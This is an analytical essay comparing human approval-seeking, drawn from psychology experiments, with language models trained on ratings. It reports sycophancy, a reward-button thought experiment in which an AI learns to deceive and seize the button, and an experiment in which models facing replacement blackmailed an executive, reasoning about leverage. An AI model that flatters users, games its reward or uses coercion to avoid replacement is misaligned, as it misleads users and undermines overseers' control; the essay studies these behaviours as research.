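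William Brady and colleagues (2021) studied what people post rather than how often. They used software to identify moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When users received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage, they tended to express more of it later. The effect was small, with twice the usual response predicting about 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. In experiments with 240 people on a simulated platform, participants also learned to choose outraged posts when those earned more likes.

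Users in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, but their outrage depended less on feedback. Brady and colleagues suggest that these users had already learned from the people around them that outrage was normal. A behaviour can therefore become common in a group partly through approval, then continue even when each instance gets little approval.

Both sets of results show that approval changes behaviour, including how often people act and what they say, but they don't show why. A user might enjoy the likes, want a larger audience or have formed a habit. The results also don't show that people who learn outrage from likes on Twitter become more outraged at work, because the researchers measured only the behaviour that had received the likes.

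### Whether approved behaviour spreads

Baer and Sherman (1964) tested whether approval for some actions affects an action that never receives approval. Young children talked with a puppet that nodded, opened and closed its mouth, and said odd phrases. The puppet praised the children when they copied any of these. It also sometimes pressed a bar, but never praised a child for copying that.

Several of the children also began to copy the bar-pressing. They pressed the bar less when the puppet stopped praising the other imitations, and more when the praise resumed. Psychologists call this generalised imitation. The children had apparently learned to imitate the puppet more generally, beyond the three actions it praised.

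The effect does not require approval. In *The development of imitation by reinforcing behavioral similarity to a model*, Baer, Peterson and Sherman (1967) used food to teach imitation to children with intellectual disabilities who did not imitate anyone spontaneously. The spread may come from rewarding many examples of the same kind of behaviour, whatever the reward.

The website Behaviorist Book Club describes an experiment that makes it less likely that the children copied everything to be safe because they couldn't tell which actions would earn a reward. One adult showed six girls actions that earned rewards, and another showed them actions that did not. Given a choice, the girls showed that they knew the difference, yet they copied the unrewarded actions whenever no rewarded one was available.

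Children trained to imitate may copy an adult because the adult seems to expect it. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *A variable influencing the performance of generalized imitative behaviors*, Peterson and colleagues (1971) tested 12 preschool children with an adult in or out of the room, and found that the adult's presence could turn generalized imitation on and off. This suggests that part of what looked like a trained habit was a response to being watched, which fits a wish to please, or to avoid displeasing, better than an automatic habit. But the adult's presence could also have become a cue for the habit, because an adult had been there throughout the training.

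Approval for saying certain words can also affect what people draw. Dixon cites a 1962 study in which Timmons rewarded people for saying words connected with buildings. They later drew more buildings and did not seem aware of the connection. Both tasks involved buildings, so the training may have brought buildings to mind more than it changed what people wanted.

In these studies, the new behaviour usually appeared in the same place and soon after the training. Stokes and Baer (1977) reviewed research on whether the effects of reward-based treatments carry over to other places, other people and longer periods. They found that about half of the work on generalisation relied on what they called "train and hope", in which researchers changed a behaviour in one setting and then checked whether it appeared elsewhere, without having done anything to help it spread. They concluded that therapists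 should assume a change will not spread unless they plan for it, for example by training with several people or in several places.

In an experiment published in 1974, Stokes, Baer and Jackson taught four children in an institution to greet people by waving. With one trainer, three of the children learned to wave but seldom waved at other staff. After a second trainer joined in, these three waved at many of the more than 20 staff members who had taken no part in the training. The fourth child did so after training with only one person. For the other three, a second trainer was enough to show them that the greeting was not just for one person.

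In *Cumulative Record* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2024), Skinner says that behaviour that wins attention, approval and affection may come to dominate what a person does. This could happen even if approval of one behaviour did little to encourage others. Parents, teachers and friends approve of table manners, good marks and funny stories separately, and each can become a habit on its own. Without planning to, these people also provide the variety of people and places that Stokes and Baer recommend for helping learned behaviour carry over to new situations.

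### Lasting differences in the wish for approval

If wanting approval is a general motive, people who want it more than others should show it in many situations. In 1960, Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe tried to measure how much people differ in this motive. Their questionnaire has 33 true-or-false items about conduct that most people admire but few achieve, such as always being willing to admit a mistake. They reasoned that someone who claims many of these virtues wants to make a good impression. Scores were stable, with a correlation of about 0.89 between two tests a month apart.

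High scorers behaved differently from low scorers in experiments that had little in common. They reported more enjoyment after a long session of packing spools of thread, and they were more likely to go along with a group that gave a wrong answer. In a version of Greenspoon's experiment, they responded more strongly to the experimenter's murmurs. Dixon notes that this experiment found an effect even after excluding participants who reported the connection between the murmurs and their own words, though it relied on a brief five-question interview to identify them.

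These experiments are among the best evidence that the desire for approval is general, because approval influenced the same people in conversation, in group judgments and in reports of their own feelings. They do not show why some people want approval more than others. High scorers might have grown up in homes where approval mattered more, or been born more sensitive to it.

The questionnaire may not measure what Crowne and Marlowe intended. Some people who say they admit their mistakes really do. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa (1983) compared scores on similar questionnaires with ratings from spouses and concluded that the scores reflected people's real characters more than a wish to look good. Other psychologists came to think that high scorers were mainly trying to avoid disapproval. Such a person would agree with a group to escape criticism but might not make an effort to win praise.

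Avi Assor, Guy Roth and Edward Deci (2004) studied a childhood experience that might make approval matter more. They asked college students whether their parents had shown them more affection when they did well or behaved as the parents wished, and less when they did not. Psychologists call this conditional regard. The questions covered schoolwork, sport, helping others and controlling emotions.

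Students who remembered more conditional regard were more likely to do what their parents had wanted, but also more likely to say they did so because of inner pressure. Their satisfaction when they succeeded tended to be short-lived, and they felt more shame when they failed and more resentment towards their parents. In a second study, mothers who had experienced conditional regard as children reported lower self-worth and were more likely to use it with their own daughters.

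The approved behaviour had therefore lasted into adulthood, along with a sense of compulsion that had little to do with enjoying praise. Some of these students may have wanted their parents' approval, and others may have been obeying a rule whose origin no longer mattered to them. However, the findings rely on memory, and people who resent their parents may remember them as colder than they were. Anxious children might also feel more strongly about failure and have parents who are anxious about achievement, without one causing the other. Assor and colleagues asked about the areas in which parents had applied pressure, so their results don't show whether a student who learned to study for affection would also be eager to please a stranger.

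## Where the comparison with people holds and where it fails

Parents who praise a child for studying and raters who choose agreeable answers both make the behaviour they favour more likely to happen again. But we can't conclude from this similarity alone that a model trained on approval comes to want it, as many people do. Much of what the two processes share is common to all learning from feedback, and they differ in ways that seem to matter for wanting anything.

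### What the two processes share

If approval affects models as it affects people, it should make the behaviour it favours more common. Verplanck's speakers gave more opinions when their listener agreed with them, and most of El and Zou's models became slightly more misleading or populist after learning from an audience's votes. But approval isn't the only possible cause, since imitation alone made the OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 models give in more often to users who objected.

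If the comparison holds, learning should also depend on the setting. Three of the four children who learned to wave at one trainer seldom waved at other staff until a second trainer also worked with them. Similarly, Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled their training data, although that training involved neither approval nor sycophancy.

If the comparison with people holds, behaviour should also transfer less as situations become less alike. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, agreement with opinions spread to agreement with false beliefs but not to choosing bad programs. But sycophancy about legal questions carried over almost completely to sports, perhaps because the users' messages had the same form. The comparison doesn't show which differences between situations affect transfer in a model.

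An ordinary spam filter would meet all three predictions. When office workers mark messages as junk, the filter catches more messages like those, works best on the kind of mail that office receives, and does worse on unfamiliar mail. Yet nobody thinks it wants the workers' approval. One would expect these similarities from a habit, so they are little evidence that a model has come to want approval.

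### A score that the model never sees

A child who hears "good" can notice it, remember it and try to hear it again, but a model doesn't read its score. Training uses the score only to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Skinner argued that approval becomes rewarding because drinks, help and company tend to follow it. In InstructGPT's training, each exchange ended with the score, so nothing could follow it.

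A model can still learn about its grader from text. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested usually kept or broke its promise according to what it had read about its grader. So a model can act on what a grader rewards without perceiving the grader's approval, at least when the grader is an automatic check. This doesn't explain why a model would come to value approval for its own sake.

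Models read users' messages, such as "thanks, that's perfect". If training used long conversations in which thanks usually came before a high score, a model might learn to seek thanks. This is speculative, but it would more closely resemble how a child learns to value a smile.

A single score may also convey less information than a person's reaction. In *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, Parris (2026) points out that a rater might dislike one answer because it is false and another because it interrupts the conversation, yet both get the same kind of low score. Parris compares this to telling a child only "wrong". The child can't tell whether she misunderstood the idea, made a slip or should have kept her doubts to herself, and she may learn to guess confidently instead of admitting she doesn't know.

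This is a difference of degree. Over thousands of comparisons, a reward model can learn that falsehood matters in one kind of conversation and interruption in another. Human approval can be just as ambiguous. Some people who heard "mmm-hmm" after saying plural nouns thought it meant they should stay in the same category. Parris offers the idea as a hypothesis and has not tested it.

### No more approval after training

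A person who hears that colleagues are laughing at his compliments can stop giving them the same day, but most deployed models have fixed weights, so users' reactions to an answer don't change how the model treats the next user. Lambert's *Course on RLHF and post-training* reports that GPT-4o, after an update, told someone who felt like both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". Press coverage could not reduce the model's flattery until OpenAI withdrew the update.

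A language model with fixed weights also has no known counterpart to being deprived of approval or sated with it. In Gewirtz and Baer's experiment, praise worked best on children who had just spent 20 minutes alone. A language model does no computation between messages, so it does not spend time alone. If two conversations begin with the same text, the model starts both in the same state, however much other users have just praised it.

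Memory and continued training could reduce this difference. An assistant with memory can bring a record of earlier praise into a new conversation, and regularly retraining a model on users' clicks lets their approval change its weights. But a model can have a record of praise without wanting more of it. A child who has been praised a lot may respond less to further praise, whereas a model might flatter a user more after reading that she has always enjoyed flattery.

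People and models also differ in who rewards them. When someone compliments a friend's essay, the friend's smile is the reward. In most training, the score comes from a rater or a reward model, and the later user contributes nothing to it. If the model wants approval in the way people do, we would expect it to want the user's, but training favours whatever the rater or reward model scores highly.

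People care about absent audiences too. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes observes that people can be motivated by how they would look to Jesus or even to a cartoon character, so an absent rater has some parallel in human experience. But people who imagine an audience have usually had real ones all their lives. When a model is trained on users' own clicks, the rater is the person in the conversation rather than someone absent.

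Finally, human approval is part of lasting relationships. Someone who praises every draft may please each colleague once, but the colleagues soon learn to ignore the praise. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have helped spread norms since early in human history. People also judge how others treat those who break norms. In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests that people may get angry at a rule-breaker partly to impress someone who values the rule.

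When raters score answers separately, a model that flatters one user does not lose credibility with the next rater, as a person might, because that rater knows nothing about the flattery. A bad reputation can still affect the model through its developer, as it did when OpenAI withdrew the update, but then the company, rather than the model, responds to the embarrassment.

### A drive that future AI may lack

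Base models learn from text by people who wanted approval, so they can write an anxious apology or a boast before any rater has judged them. An assistant that sounds eager to please may just be reproducing how people write, so its resemblance to people is poor evidence that training on approval affected it the way approval affects a child. But learning from this text could also help produce a model that does seek approval, if later training strengthens a character the model can already imitate who wants to be liked.

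Byrnes (2025) argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that people want approval because the brain's own reward function includes what he calls Approval Reward, whereas language models show some of the same behaviour because they imitate people. He takes no position on whether this behaviour will persist as language models become more capable, because he doubts they will ever reach human-level general intelligence.

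His main prediction is that future systems that learn mostly by reinforcement, instead of by imitating people, will have no such drive unless programmers deliberately write it into the reward function. He says nobody yet knows how to do that.

To show why ordinary rewards are not enough, Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices a robot following rules. He thinks the robot would learn something more like a desire to be noticed following rules than pride in following them, and that it would be willing to deceive. If it could see the button, it would come to want the button pressed and might eventually seize it.

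Byrnes thinks that in people, by contrast, the reward responds to thoughts as well as actions. Someone who starts saving for a car can feel proud on the first day by imagining what friends would think. A reward model normally scores only what a model writes, so on this argument approval-based training is more like the secret button than like growing up among friends.

Byrnes's 2026 notes ask whether even human honesty depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose a lie would gain someone 2 points and getting caught would cost 100. Fear of getting caught prevents the lie only if

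chance of getting caught × 100 > 2

that is, if the chance is above 2%. An AI clever enough to push the chance below that would have no such reason to be honest. Byrnes argues with himself about this at length, because he notices that he minds lying even when the other person wouldn't care. He concludes that motives such as pride in honesty can survive without a fear of exposure, but only if they develop in the right way.

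Byrnes uses a wine lover called Bob to describe two ways pride might develop. Bob might take pride in knowing about wine because people he admires know about it, or because he loved wine first and came to admire others who did. For AI, Byrnes prefers something like the second. He would start with a dislike of confusion and hope that it grows into pride in honesty. Starting with a wish for someone's approval seems riskier to him, because appearing honest is probably easier to learn than being honest. He would still include some desire for real people's approval, since it also encourages respect for what they want.

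One reader of the 2025 essay pointed out that training on human feedback is itself approval training, applied to a model that has already learned how approval-seeking people behave, and that too much of it can cause sycophancy. Byrnes largely agreed. His contrast between people and AI therefore applies mainly to systems that aren't first trained on human text, and it gives little reason to rule out approval-seeking in current chatbots.

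Another reader suggested that an AI might learn to seek approval without an inborn drive, because doing what one's community likes is a good rule when the future is hard to predict. Someone who tips a waiter he will never see again may be keeping up a habit that usually benefits him. Byrnes replied that a capable agent would learn when the rule stops helping. People learn to wear boots in snow, but once they understand why, they sometimes go without them.

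Another complaint was that the idea is too loose. If the desire for approval can explain why someone saves for a car, it can explain almost anything, and it is hard to say what it predicts that other motives don't. A defender answered that psychologists already accept social reward and that only its importance is in question. That may be true, but it doesn't identify a prediction that would distinguish approval from other motives.

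One reader also noted that approval influences people only if they care about the approver. People don't choose their lunch to please birds, even though birds have preferences. An AI with an approval drive might likewise care what other AI systems think and ignore people. Byrnes said that this could only be discussed with a detailed design. In later notes, he suggested that programmers could choose whose approval the system values, perhaps with software that recognises particular people on video.

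### Sycophancy as appeasement

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) applies the human comparison more directly to present-day models, treating sycophancy as a response to a troubled relationship. The term "Hofstadter–Möbius loop" comes from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, where it describes the breakdown of HAL, a computer given contradictory orders.

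Hryszko argues that chatbots also receive contradictory orders in training. Approval-based training rewards them for serving users, while safety training on disguised harmful requests rewards them for suspecting users. The user becomes a source of both reward and danger, much as some caregivers both comfort and frighten a child. Psychologists call the child's resulting behaviour disorganised attachment. On this view, sycophancy is appeasement, and a model turns to coercion when appeasement can't remove a threat. Hryszko is comparing patterns of behaviour and does not claim that models have feelings or attachments.

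To test the idea, Hryszko had models play Alex, an assistant that manages a company's email. The emails reveal that the chief executive is having an affair and that the company plans to replace Alex. One version of the prompt added neutral facts about the company, another added that colleagues trusted and valued Alex, and a third added that some employees doubted AI and that a performance review was coming. The table shows how often each model used blackmail or other coercion in 200 trials per version.

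| Model | Neutral | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trust version cut Gemini's use of coercion by more than half, far more than chance would explain. Hryszko also predicted that distrust would increase coercion, but Gemini's rate was slightly lower with distrust than with the neutral text. The other models used coercion too rarely for the differences to be very informative.

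The models' written reasoning changed more widely. Claude reasoned about leverage or bargaining in 80% of trials in the neutral version and 40% in the trust version, although it almost never used coercion in either. However, one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified all the actions and reasoning, and no human checked its classifications.

Hryszko also claims that trust works fully only when the model can reason privately. In a second experiment on Gemini, trust reduced coercion from 42% to 20% when the model had a private scratchpad, and from 42.4% to 35% when it did not. The first reduction is about 15 points larger, but with 100 trials per version, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, and a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in eight. Gemini used the scratchpad in only 27% of the trust trials, which makes it less likely that private reasoning explains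 the result.

The trust version changed several things at once. It described warm colleagues, gave Alex 18 months of shared history and included a statement that nobody was testing it. It also changed the kind of story the model was continuing. In human writing, a valued colleague is less likely to blackmail the boss than a newcomer the reader knows nothing about. A model that only imitated such writing could produce the same result without any learned relationship to users.

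The experiment measured coercion rather than sycophancy, and it changed only the prompt. It shows that describing a relationship can change how at least one model behaves. To show that approval-based training created the pattern, researchers would have to vary that training. Hryszko proposes varying the mix of cooperative and adversarial material.

Hryszko's only direct illustration of appeasement is a screenshot that a user posted online. The user had asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether its favourite colour was blue. The model wrote in its reasoning that he could never guess the colour but "I have to be nice to him", and then told him he was right. Hryszko presents this as an anecdote, not as evidence. The words are as consistent with a learned rule of politeness as with fear or a wish to please.

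### Tests that would separate the accounts

One explanation is that approval-based training gives a model a lasting desire for people's approval that works as it does in people. Another is that the ratings changed the probabilities of different answers, and the model's behaviour follows from those changes and the text it is given. Both explanations predict more flattery after training, so a test to tell them apart has to vary something that matters to people but that the ratings did not reward. Each test should also include the same model before approval-based training, because a model that imitates human text may behave like a person for that reason alone.

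One test would vary how much approval a model has just received. In a group chat, one user would thank the model warmly either twice or 16 times for easy tasks, and then a second user would show it a weak essay. If the model has an appetite for approval, 16 compliments should partly satisfy that appetite, and the model should flatter the second user less. On the training account, flattery should stay the same or even increase, because praise fits a friendly conversation. The experiments on children gave mixed evidence that approval can satisfy a general appetite, so if flattery didn't drop, that would be only weak evidence against the human account. A clear drop that appeared only after approval-based training would be hard to explain on the training account.

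A second test would vary how long the relationship will last. Two users would send the same weak essay, one saying that she plans to work with the assistant every week and the other that she will never use it again. People usually care more about what someone thinks of them if they will meet that person again, though this could make them either kinder or more honest.

Before running the test, researchers could use the reward model to score flattering and frank answers to both messages. If the flattering answer scores higher by the same amount in each case, then under the ideal formula, training multiplies the odds of flattery equally for both users, and any difference between them in log-odds should stay the same. Training on other prompts could make this prediction less accurate, but if training greatly widened the difference in many such pairs, that would favour the human account.

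In the most direct test, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same questions with the same raters, but show only one copy its score on each answer before the next question. The raters' tastes would have to vary unpredictably, so that a score gave no hint about how to answer the next question. Both copies would then do new tasks in which they could either finish the work properly or win a high score from a careless checker.

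If seeing approval matters to models as it does to people, the copy that saw its scores should try to get a high score from the checker more often than the other copy. If the ratings only make particular answers more likely, the two copies should behave similarly. A large difference would mean that hiding the score, as developers normally do, removes part of what leads people to want approval.
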